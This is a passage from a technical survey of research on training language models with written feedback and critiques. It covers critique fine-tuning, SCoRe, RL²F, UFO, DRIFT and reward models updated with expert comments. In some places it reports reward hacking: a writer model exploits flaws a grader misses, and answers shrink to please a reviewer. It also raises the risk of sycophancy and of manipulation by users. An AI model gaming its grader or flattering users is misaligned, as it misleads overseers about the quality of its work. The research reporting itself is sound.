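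None of these benchmarks measures how well a model uses criticism from others, because the trained model answers each new question without receiving any feedback. A critique of a wrong solution often contains the right reasoning, so the model may be learning mathematics from GPT-4o as well as how to find errors. Comparing it with a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers partly controls for this, but a critique may explain the difficult step more fully than an ordinary solution does.

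The experiment closest to a test of whether the trained model could use feedback had it critique and revise its own answers, which made it slightly less accurate. At the same low sampling temperature, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 78.8% when it answered directly, 77.9% when it wrote critiques in a separate step and 77.2% when it answered and critiqued in one pass. In one case the model correctly calculated that four bowls and four glasses make 16 pairs, then rejected its own reasoning. Learning to write critiques clearly hadn't taught the model to improve its answers by critiquing them, but the experiment doesn't show how it would use a good critique from someone else.

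### Six hundred critiques of one problem

A follow-up, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), suggests that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. Its training set came from a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued all 100. Removing faulty critiques, and then the longest and shortest of the rest, left 600 examples.

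Training on critiques of solutions to a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%. Other researchers, using a stricter evaluation, had measured the model at 32.2% without this training, which reduces the gain from about 15 points to 10. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the score to 22.9%. Reinforcement learning on one problem reached 40.2% but took over 120 hours of GPU time, while training on the critiques took about five.

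One problem about a sail can't teach a model the range of mathematics in these benchmarks, so the critiques more likely led the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, perhaps by getting it to check its steps. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 4.2 points. The sail problem also gave the best results of the four the researchers tried, so a typical problem would probably help somewhat less.

### Training on critique and revision together

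*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read its earlier answer, write a critique and then write a revision, a step that Critique Fine-Tuning leaves out. In the notation above, the loss for a wrong first answer is −log p(f, z | x, y).

The starting models were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had been trained on its outputs. These models often reconsider their reasoning while they work, but they were poor at reviewing a finished answer. When asked to do so, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote an informative critique in none of the test cases, and the 32-billion-parameter version did in 8.5%.

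To build the training data, Xu and colleagues told a strong model whether each answer was right and had it write a critique. If the answer was wrong, a strong model also wrote a revision, which they kept only if it reached the correct result. Adding some ordinary solutions brought the total to 1,730 examples. In use, the trained 7B model could revise its answer up to three times and stopped when it judged the answer correct.

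The 7B model averaged 61.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on ordinary solutions to the same questions and 51.1% before training. Half of the 8-point advantage comes from GPQA, where the 7B model scored 44.4% against the other model's 24.2%. Since 24.2% is no better than guessing, some of that gap may come from answers that were easier for the scoring program to read. On AIME 2024, the advantage was 9.3 points.

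Training on revisions as well as critiques may help a model use its own reviews, although Xu and colleagues used a different kind of model from Wang, Yue and Chen. The critiques came from the model itself, so this experiment didn't test objections from someone else, which may identify errors the model can't detect or use terms it wouldn't use.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained models to predict an answer from the feedback that answer received, and call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Tayal and colleagues group it with methods that train on revisions, but this policy learns to write the answer that the feedback describes, even a bad one.

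If the model learns this perfectly, it follows Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, f) ∝ p₀(y | x) × p(f | x, y)

Here p₀ is the model before training, and the last term is the probability that the reviewer would give feedback f to answer y. Suppose the original model answers £24 in 70% of cases and £8 in 30%. A reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the £8 answers and, by mistake, about 5% of the £24 answers. With that praise in front of the question, the trained model should answer £8 with probability

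(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Supervised training on critiques and revisions lets developers use both good and bad answers without turning comments into scores. A comment such as "correct, but too long" can be used as written.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. In the offline stage, the base model wrote eight answers to each question. For questions with both right and wrong answers, GPT-5-nano reviewed one of each, and the researchers trained the model to produce each answer when given its review. In the online stage, they put praise in front of new questions, collected the model's answers and had GPT-5-nano review those too. They then trained the model on each answer with its actual review. If the model had written a bad answer after the praise, it learned to associate that answer with criticism.

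Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% |
| RL with numerical scores from the same reviewer | 38.4% |
| Writing the reviewer's critiques | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the online stage, after which the method matched RL. The offline stage alone did slightly worse than imitating only the correct answers.

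The last row shows that learning to write short, general reviews left the base model far worse than no training at all. In the experiments by Wang, Yue and Chen, the same model improved by 11 points when it learned to write GPT-4o's critiques. The two studies used different questions and benchmarks, but the content of the critiques probably matters most. Learning to write detailed critiques gives a model practice in mathematics, which it hardly gets from learning to write comments like "unclear and disorganized". Short reviews do less harm in Luo's method because the model only reads them.

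After the offline stage, the model responded to the feedback in its prompt. On MATH-500, it got 68.5% right when praise preceded the question and 17.1% when harsh criticism did. A comment that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment preceded the question.

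This method uses feedback to control what the model writes, which differs from training it to act on feedback in conversation. A user who calls an answer "unclear and disorganized" wants the next one to be clear, but Luo's model has learned to produce an answer that fits that description. The researchers put the feedback between special markers before the question, which may prevent this behavior in ordinary conversation, but they didn't test that. They list multi-turn conversations as future work.

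The online stage could also go wrong when the praise mentioned length. If the model aimed for "concise" answers, the reviewer approved of short ones, and each round of training made the answers shorter until the researchers removed comments about length.

### Scoring critiques by their revisions

All of these methods depend on good critiques, and a critique that reads well may still be of little use. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, which scores a critique by its utility, the probability that a revision another model writes with it is better than the first answer.

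To estimate a critique's utility, the researchers had the model that wrote the first answer produce five revisions using that critique. A judge model compared each revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order to reduce bias. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the utility is the average over the ten comparisons. Seven wins, one tie and two losses would give a utility of 0.75.

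The critic learns to write useful critiques more often. Its ideal distribution after training is

p*(f | x, y) ∝ p(f | x, y) × exp(utility of f / β)

where p is the critic before training and a smaller β makes the change stronger. If two critiques start out equally probable, their utilities are 0.75 and 0.45, and β is 0.3, the better one becomes e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a more common approach, in which a judge model reads two critiques, picks the better one, and the critic learns from its choices. The table shows average utility, multiplied by 100, as judged by GPT-4:

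| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

When the models revised their answers without a critique, the score was 72.6. Three of the five untrained critics scored between 64 and 71, which is worse than having no critic. Utility has to be compared with this baseline, as in the earlier example with 100 questions. The baseline matters less for training, because the method compares critiques of the same answer, which share the same baseline.

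Human evaluation showed a similar gap between how good a critique looks and how much it helps. Evaluators liked critiques from the critic trained on preferred critiques better than those from an untrained critic or a much larger one, but critiques from all three led to revisions of about the same quality. The critic trained on preferred critiques tended to analyse errors at length and give vague advice, whereas the critic trained on utility more often listed concrete steps.

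Training the critic also improved accuracy on MATH, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste. With Llama 3 8B as critic, accuracy after revision rose from 25.4% to 32.3% once the critic was trained, compared with 22.9% for revision without a critique. However, a critic can also raise accuracy by solving the problem and passing on the answer. Yu and colleagues trained only the critics, so their results show that better feedback produces better revisions from the same model. They note that they didn't train any model to make better use of critiques.

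### Filtering critiques before training

Developers can also discard poor critiques before training on them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance.

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. The first answer may have been right already, since the filter checks only the revision. If the small model responds to the correct answer of £8 with "Check your units" and the larger model repeats £8, the filter keeps the critique. The larger model may also have fixed a mistake just by trying again. Suppose it has answered 100 questions wrongly, and a second try would correct 20 of them without a critique and 30 with one. A filter that checks only correctness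 keeps 30 critiques, although about 20 of those answers would have been corrected without one.

The relevance check removes vague advice and comments about the wrong thing. It can't show that even a relevant critique caused the correction, because the model might have made the same correction without it. Researchers could test this with the controls described earlier, in which the model retries without feedback or with feedback on another answer. But running these controls several times for every critique takes a lot of compute, which may be why filters usually use weaker checks.

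Jin, Li and colleagues tested how much critique quality matters before doing any training. The larger model was the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and the critic was a 3.8-billion-parameter version. A question counted as solved if any of 16 final answers was correct. They took the "helpful" critique from an attempt where revision had corrected a wrong answer, and the "harmful" critique from one where revision had made a right answer wrong, when such attempts existed.

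| Final answers | GPQA | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 separate answers, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Each revised with its own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| All revised with one helpful critique | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| All revised with one random critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| All revised with one harmful critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA, the harmful critique eliminated the benefit of revising. On IFEval, the model still scored 10 points higher with the harmful critique than with separate answers, so much of the gain there may come from reconsidering the answer. Testing revision without a critique would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include it. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the helpful critiques, so the result for those critiques is closer to the best a filter could achieve than to what a practical filter would.

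Each model was then trained on the filtered critiques to reproduce, without seeing a critique, the predictions it made when it could see one. Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on 121 GPQA questions, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The models received no critiques during these tests, so the gains came from changes to their weights.

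Jin, Li and colleagues didn't train a model on unfiltered critiques, so the filter's contribution is unknown. Filtering made a large difference in the earlier experiment with WildChat complaints, but that filter scored the rewritten answers rather than the complaints. Scheurer and colleagues found that selection added 7.8 percentage points to the share of revisions that fixed the main fault, but they measured this in the training data, before training a model on it.

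## Reinforcement learning and distillation from written feedback

Filtering can improve a set of recorded corrections, but the mistakes in it still come from another model or from an earlier version of the model being trained. As training proceeds, the model makes different mistakes. Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch because the model writes its own answers during training and has to correct its current errors.

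### Two ways recorded corrections fail

Kumar and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024, when they tried to teach Gemini models to revise their answers without outside help. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of answers to the same question, one wrong and one right. As training went on, the model got better at correcting first answers that the original model had written, but worse at correcting its own.

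A coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro had a similar result. After training on pairs, the model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. When it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other failure is that the model repeats its first answer instead of correcting it. The fine-tuned Gemini model described earlier is an extreme case, because it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. On-policy data doesn't solve this by itself. When Kumar and colleagues used RL and rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn that reward by correcting a bad first answer, or by writing a good first answer and repeating it. The two strategies can score equally well on the training questions, but only correcting helps on a new question that the model first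 gets wrong.

### How SCoRe rewarded a change of answer

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to make repetition less attractive. Its training has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve by changing what it does on the second attempt.
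2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) for the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus.

With α = 2, the second answer earns the following:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 = 0 |
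| Right | Wrong | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The bonus rewards a correction more than a repeated right answer, so it might encourage a model to answer wrongly at first and then correct itself. The results showed no sign of this, as first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

On a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% with its first answers and 64.4% with its second after SCoRe training. The paper reports this 4.4-point gain as an improvement of 15.6 points, because the original model lost 11.2 points by revising. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which revision corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

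Corrections mattered more in coding. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, the original model corrected 7.9% of problems and the trained one 15.2%.

Both parts of the design seem to help, although the evidence is thin. Without the first stage, the gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. Each drop is about ten answers out of 500.

The model again received no real feedback between its two answers, so SCoRe trained it to check its own work but not to use feedback from someone else.

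### One episode of RL²F

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, added that practice. Their method, RL²F (reinforcement learning with language feedback), comes from Google DeepMind and turns any question with a checkable answer into a short lesson between a student model and a teacher model. With the pens question, an episode could run like this:

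1. The student answers £24, and an automatic checker marks it wrong.
2. The teacher, which can see the correct answer, writes a hint that doesn't reveal it: "Look again at what £2 buys."
3. The student works out that 12 pens are four packs, but answers £4.
4. The teacher replies that the number of packs is right but that the student hasn't used the price.
5. The student answers £8. The checker accepts it, the student earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends.

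The student earns nothing if its answer is still wrong at the last permitted turn, even if it agreed with a hint or sounded persuaded. Acknowledging feedback and then repeating the same wrong answer, as Llama 4 Scout did with the rectangle problem, therefore earns no reward.

The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution or the results of hidden tests. A text search and a judge model flagged only 0.3% of the hints given to untrained models for revealing the answer, so leaked answers probably explain little of the students' success.

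### Why a reward for one answer doesn't teach this

In single-turn RL, the episode would end at step 1. The £24 answer would get no reward, and training would make the model less likely to give that answer when it sees only the question. The model never writes anything after a hint, so its reward can't depend on how it uses one.

Single-turn RL may even make models worse at revising. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that a model trained this way gave the same wrong answer every time on about 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row. They also compared published models before and after RL. The share of distinct answers over several turns fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

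Part of the reason is that RL concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Suppose a model ignores feedback and draws each new answer from the same probabilities q(y). The chance that two of its answers match is

Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H)

where H is the entropy of its answers. If the model splits evenly between £24 and £8, the chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If training moves it to 90% and 10%, the chance rises to 0.82. This may also help explain why Jiang and colleagues saw the least improvement on questions where a model's answers had low entropy.

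### What RL²F improved

Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a model that answers without a long reasoning phase, on competition mathematics. They compared RL²F with single-turn RL and with supervised training on worked solutions. All three improved the first answer by about the same amount, but RL²F's lead over the other two grew with each round of hints. This is good evidence that RL²F improved the model's use of feedback in conversation, because better first answers can't explain the widening gap. The skill also transferred to programming, where the teacher saw test cases and single-turn RL had barely helped.

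They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, on a private set of harder mathematics questions. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both received hints. The next table shows its accuracy on three subjects outside mathematics, again with hints from a teacher:

| Test | Untrained | Single-turn RL | RL²F | Gain from RL²F |
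| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguini (linguistics puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% | 14.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 3.7 |
| ARC-AGI (abstract pattern puzzles) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% | 3.1 |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% | 6.9 |

Two-thirds of the average gain comes from Linguini. The gain on the other two tests averages 3.4 points, which is still better than single-turn RL. The scores combine first answers with later ones, and the comparison doesn't include a run in which the trained model retried without hints. Some of the gain could therefore come from better first answers, or from a greater tendency to try something new regardless of the hint.

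Two transcripts show the change in behavior on a question about how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. The untrained model gave the same wrong formula three times. It first argued for keeping its answer, then stopped reasoning altogether. The trained model changed its approach after each hint and was right on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues say the untrained model lacks "in-context plasticity", and this lack looks like the feedback resistance described earlier.

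They also tested the trained Gemini model on ten tasks with no teacher, including Wordle, poker and solving a maze. The averages printed in the paper don't match the individual task results, which average 48.8 for the untrained model, 48.3 after single-turn RL and 53.5 after RL²F. The gain of 4.8 points over the untrained model is close to the one the paper reports, but three tasks account for most of it: a word-grouping puzzle (+19.0), the maze (+12.5) and decoding circuits (+8.5). The average gain on the other seven is about 1 point, and the model became slightly worse at editing code and at a word-chain game.

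### Learning to predict the teacher

In a variant of RL²F, the student also learns to predict the teacher's hints. Training adds the critique objective from the previous section, −log p(f | x, y), to the reward for a correct answer. The teacher wrote each hint with access to the solution, but the student has only the question and the failed attempt, so it needs to find the error itself to predict the hint well.

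At test time, the trained model criticizes its own answer and then revises it, without access to the solution. It improved more over several turns than a model that received hints from a teacher with the solution. Wang, Yue and Chen had found no such benefit when they trained a model only to write critiques. The students in RL²F were also trained to revise, which may be why they could use their own criticism.

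In RL²F, the teacher gives feedback only after a wrong answer, so the student never has to defend a correct one. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this kind of training could encourage sycophancy.

### Cheaper feedback and cheaper training

RL²F needs a teacher to write hints and a student to hold long conversations throughout training. Other researchers have tried to reduce one of these demands, or to use feedback only where it helps most. Liu and colleagues' method, UFO (Unary Feedback as Observation), replaced the hints with the words "try again". Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, used a similarly brief message but recorded all the conversations before training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, used full written feedback, but only on questions where every attempt had failed.

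| | UFO | DRIFT | MulFeRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback during training | "Try again" after a wrong answer | "Incorrect. Please think again." | A written critique when all eight attempts fail |
| Training method | RL on new conversations | Supervised training on recorded conversations, weighted by success | RL on new answers, plus a comparison of answers before and after feedback |
| Cost | High, and grows with the number of turns | Close to ordinary supervised training | Higher than the other RL methods tested |
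| Test | Up to five attempts | Up to five attempts | One attempt, no feedback |
| Model | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
| Average with single-turn RL → with this method | 51.2% → 60.2% | 51.2% → 60.5% | 61.2% → 68.4% |

The figures for UFO and DRIFT come from the same experiment by Mu and colleagues. The MulFeRL figures aren't comparable with these because they come from a different model and different benchmarks, and measure only first answers.

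### What "try again" teaches

UFO gives a smaller reward for a correct answer the later it comes, and subtracts a penalty for repeated answers. In one version, a correct answer on turn n gets a reward of 0.5ⁿ. If a model answers £24, £24 and then £8, which is correct, it gets 0.5³ = 0.125 before the penalty. It gave two distinct answers in three turns, so the penalty is half what it would be for giving the same answer three times. Reducing the reward for later answers cut the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate.

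Liu and colleagues trained the models below on mathematics and gave them up to five attempts at each question:

| Model and test | Untrained | Single-turn RL | UFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 51.6% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 72.3% | 73.4% | 80.5% |
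| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 62.5% | 50.8% | 56.9% |

UFO beat single-turn RL on all six, but the multiple-choice results need care. MMLU, like GPQA, normally offers four options, so a model can again succeed just by eliminating rejected ones. Even five independent random guesses would succeed 76% of the time:

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

On GPQA, both models stayed well below that after training, so they must often have repeated rejected answers or failed to give a readable one. Where UFO raised multiple-choice scores, the model may have learned to eliminate options without understanding the questions any better. Mu and colleagues found examples of such blind guessing in models trained with UFO.

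Training and testing with the minimal message "try again" gave a peak success rate about 8% higher than leaving the message blank, and other phrasings worked about as well. Since the message doesn't include what went wrong, the model gets practice at recognizing a rejection and trying something else, which is a more limited skill than working out what a critique implies.

### How DRIFT avoids repeated conversations

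UFO has to generate new conversations for every update. DRIFT generates them once, with the original model, and gives each one a weight:

w = exp(R / β) / average of exp(R / β) for that question

The score R is higher for conversations that reach a right answer in few turns, and repeated answers lower it. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how sharply the weights favor the best conversations. Suppose four conversations about one question score 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, because the first was right at once, the second was right on its second turn, and the other two failed. Their weights are about 2.9, 1.1, 0 and 0. Ordinary supervised training with these weights makes the successful answers more likely, and the failures have almost no effect.

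Mu and colleagues derive these weights from the same goal as RL, which is to earn more reward without moving too far from the original model. They depart from the derivation by training only on the last answer in each conversation. Applying the weight to every answer would also reinforce the earlier wrong ones, and accuracy was lower when they tried this.

DRIFT matched UFO on Qwen2.5 3B and came within half a point of it on Llama 3.1 8B (55.6% against 56.1%). Unweighted supervised training on five-turn conversations reached only 54.9% and 50.0%. These results may not conflict with the finding that supervised training on recorded corrections fails, because the tests differ. Kumar and colleagues didn't tell their model whether its first answer was wrong, so it could lose points by changing a right one. Mu and colleagues stop at the first right answer and say "incorrect" after every wrong one,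 so changing an answer can't lower the score.

DRIFT can reinforce only behavior that the original model already shows at least occasionally, so it depends especially heavily on the starting model. Recording new conversations partway through training brought a modest further gain.

### Written feedback for questions a model always fails

MulFeRL deals with the problem described at the start, where RL that compares a group of answers learns nothing if all of them are wrong. The standard version of this RL is called GRPO. For each question, MulFeRL samples eight answers. If some are right and some wrong, it applies GRPO as usual. If all eight fail, GPT-4o summarizes what went wrong and suggests how to fix it, and the model writes eight new answers with that advice inserted into its reasoning. It gets up to two rounds of advice. What happens next depends on the new answers:

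- If some are right, GRPO can now compare them.
- If all are right, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so MulFeRL trains the model to prefer the new answers to the failed ones from the round before.
- If all are still wrong after the last round, the question has no effect on the model.

Qwen2.5 7B averaged 30.2% on eight mathematics and science tests before training, 39.6% after training with GRPO, and 46.3% after training with MulFeRL. The models received no feedback during these tests, so the scores measure what they had learned in training. In a separate test on university-level theorems, GPT-4o commented on the models' wrong answers, and the MulFeRL model scored higher than the others after every round.

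MulFeRL also gives the model extra attempts at hard questions, which could help even if the advice were useless. Li and colleagues didn't test extra attempts without advice, but they did vary which model wrote the advice. Qwen3 4B averaged 61.2% with plain GRPO, 61.3% with advice from a much smaller model, 65.6% with advice from its own original version, and 68.4% with advice from GPT-4o. The extra attempts alone therefore probably contribute little, unless the small model's advice was bad enough to cancel their benefit. Without a stronger model's advice, Qwen3 4B still achieved about 60% of the gain it made with GPT-4o's.

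In the same experiments, Li and colleagues tested a version of Song and colleagues' method that also learns to predict critiques. It scored 1.5 points above GRPO on Qwen3 4B and 0.5 points below it on Qwen2.5 7B, so predicting critiques doesn't reliably improve first answers.

### Training with and without the feedback in view

Feedback can help a model write a better answer during training, but the deployed model may have to answer without it. *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for both situations. A rule-based checker describes the faults in each first answer, and the model writes several new answers given that description. One training objective rewards the model for using the description well, and the other makes the successful answers more likely when the model sees only the original question.

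On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints, FBOS-RL reached GRPO's best result with about a third fewer sampled answers on Llama 3.1 8B and about half as many on Qwen3 14B. When both methods sampled the same number of answers, FBOS-RL's best results were 8% and 6% higher than GRPO's in relative terms, so extra sampling can't explain the advantage.

### Learning from what users say next

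RL²F, UFO, DRIFT and MulFeRL all need a way to check whether an answer is right, which ordinary conversations lack. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use self-distillation, training the model to imitate how it would answer if it were also given the user's next message.

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method puts the complaint into the prompt and has the model score its old answer again, token by token. For each token yᵢ, it calculates

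Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | conversation, next message) − log p(yᵢ | conversation)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.06 after it, A is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training makes the comma less likely next time, when there is no complaint to read. Tokens that became more likely after the complaint are reinforced. The model never has to write a new answer, and nobody has to label the complaint.

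This method trains the model to keep the changes that feedback produces in conversation, so it works only if the model already responds to feedback there. If a model doesn't follow a correction in its prompt, the two probabilities are nearly equal and it learns almost nothing. For the same reason, irrelevant messages have little effect on training. When a user asked for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, the values of A for the email were close to zero.

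The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. They also trained one on the same number of conversations chosen at random from WildChat, the larger collection behind it:

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts (mathematics and coding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
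| Qwen3 8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B (after SFT), WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |

Most of the gains are small, but supervised training did much worse. Imitating the replies in WildFeedback cut Qwen3 4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, while learning from users' reactions to the same replies raised it to 46.1. Random conversations produced smaller gains than WildFeedback, which selects for dissatisfied users, and this suggests that the content of the feedback matters.

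The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, judges preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted. Such fast adaptation is a risk if users push for something harmful, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a benign correction from a manipulative one. As in the vegan pasta example, if feedback from many users is pooled, one person's request can change the answers that everyone gets.

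### Renewing a reward model with expert comments

Written feedback can also train the model that hands out the rewards. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks with no answer key, where expert judgment is good but too scarce to cover every training example. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment. Larger Claude models played the expert. The method that worked best has three steps:

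1. The expert comments on a sample of answers and scores them. A copy of the smaller model learns from these judgments to act as the grader.
2. RL trains the writer on the grader's scores.
3. After a few hundred steps, the expert judges a sample of the writer's latest answers, the grader learns from those, and RL continues.

Without the third step, the writer learns to produce work whose flaws the grader misses. Its scores from the grader keep rising while the expert's opinion of its work falls.

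To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method recovered:

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
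| Smaller model with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer judgments |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For the stories, recovering 80% means a rise of about 31 points instead of 39. Putting feedback in the prompt took little compute, but it stopped helping after the first update, and for Haiku it did no better than a grader without feedback.

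The expert's comments seem to matter more than the scores. A grader trained only to predict the scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of RL after every update, even with as much data as the most expensive version. A grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. But the score-only grader also gave just a number, while the others wrote out their reasoning before scoring, which may explain part of the difference.

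Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model that could write thousands of detailed reviews in a consistent style. Human experts may write less and disagree with one another more.

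## How supervised data and preference labels limit later training

Supervised training shapes the model that RL starts from, which affects how much the model can learn from rewards. Preference tuning similarly depends on the quality of its labels. Faults in the supervised data or the labels can limit what the model later learns through weight updates, even if all the later feedback is correct.

### Selecting instruction data

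*LIMA* (2023) showed that a strong base model could give competitive answers to a wide range of prompts after fine-tuning on just 1,000 carefully curated examples. But writing such examples took a lot of effort, and the model was less robust than commercial ones.

Later methods automate the selection. *From Selection to Refinement* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods by whether they select for quality, diversity, difficulty or a combination. A quality filter may have a language model score each example. A common measure of difficulty compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the instruction. Selection by fit, described earlier, takes fairly little compute, because Zhang and colleagues ran the model over each candidate answer only once, without computing gradients.

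Training on a selected subset of the data doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues compared five selection methods on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The best one kept 5,000 of them and raised the average on seven benchmarks from 54.3% to 58.5%. All of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 44.5% to 74.1%. The other six scores fell slightly on average. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, three of the five methods did worse than training on the full data set.

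These scores come from tests run right after supervised training, as in most work on data selection, and don't show how much a model can still learn from feedback. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, point out that developers usually choose the data that gives the best scores at this stage and expect the same model to be the best after RL.

### Why RL needs both right and wrong answers

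The full version of GRPO, the group-based RL described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is the weight that answer gets in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example with three right answers out of eight, each right answer now gets a weight of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the group still gives no training signal.

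Suppose the model solves a question with probability p and writes G independent answers. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Two models with the same score can give RL very different amounts to work with. Model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B solves every question half the time. With groups of eight:

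| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Groups with a learning signal | 0% | 99.2% |
| Questions solved at least once in eight tries | 50% | 99.6% |

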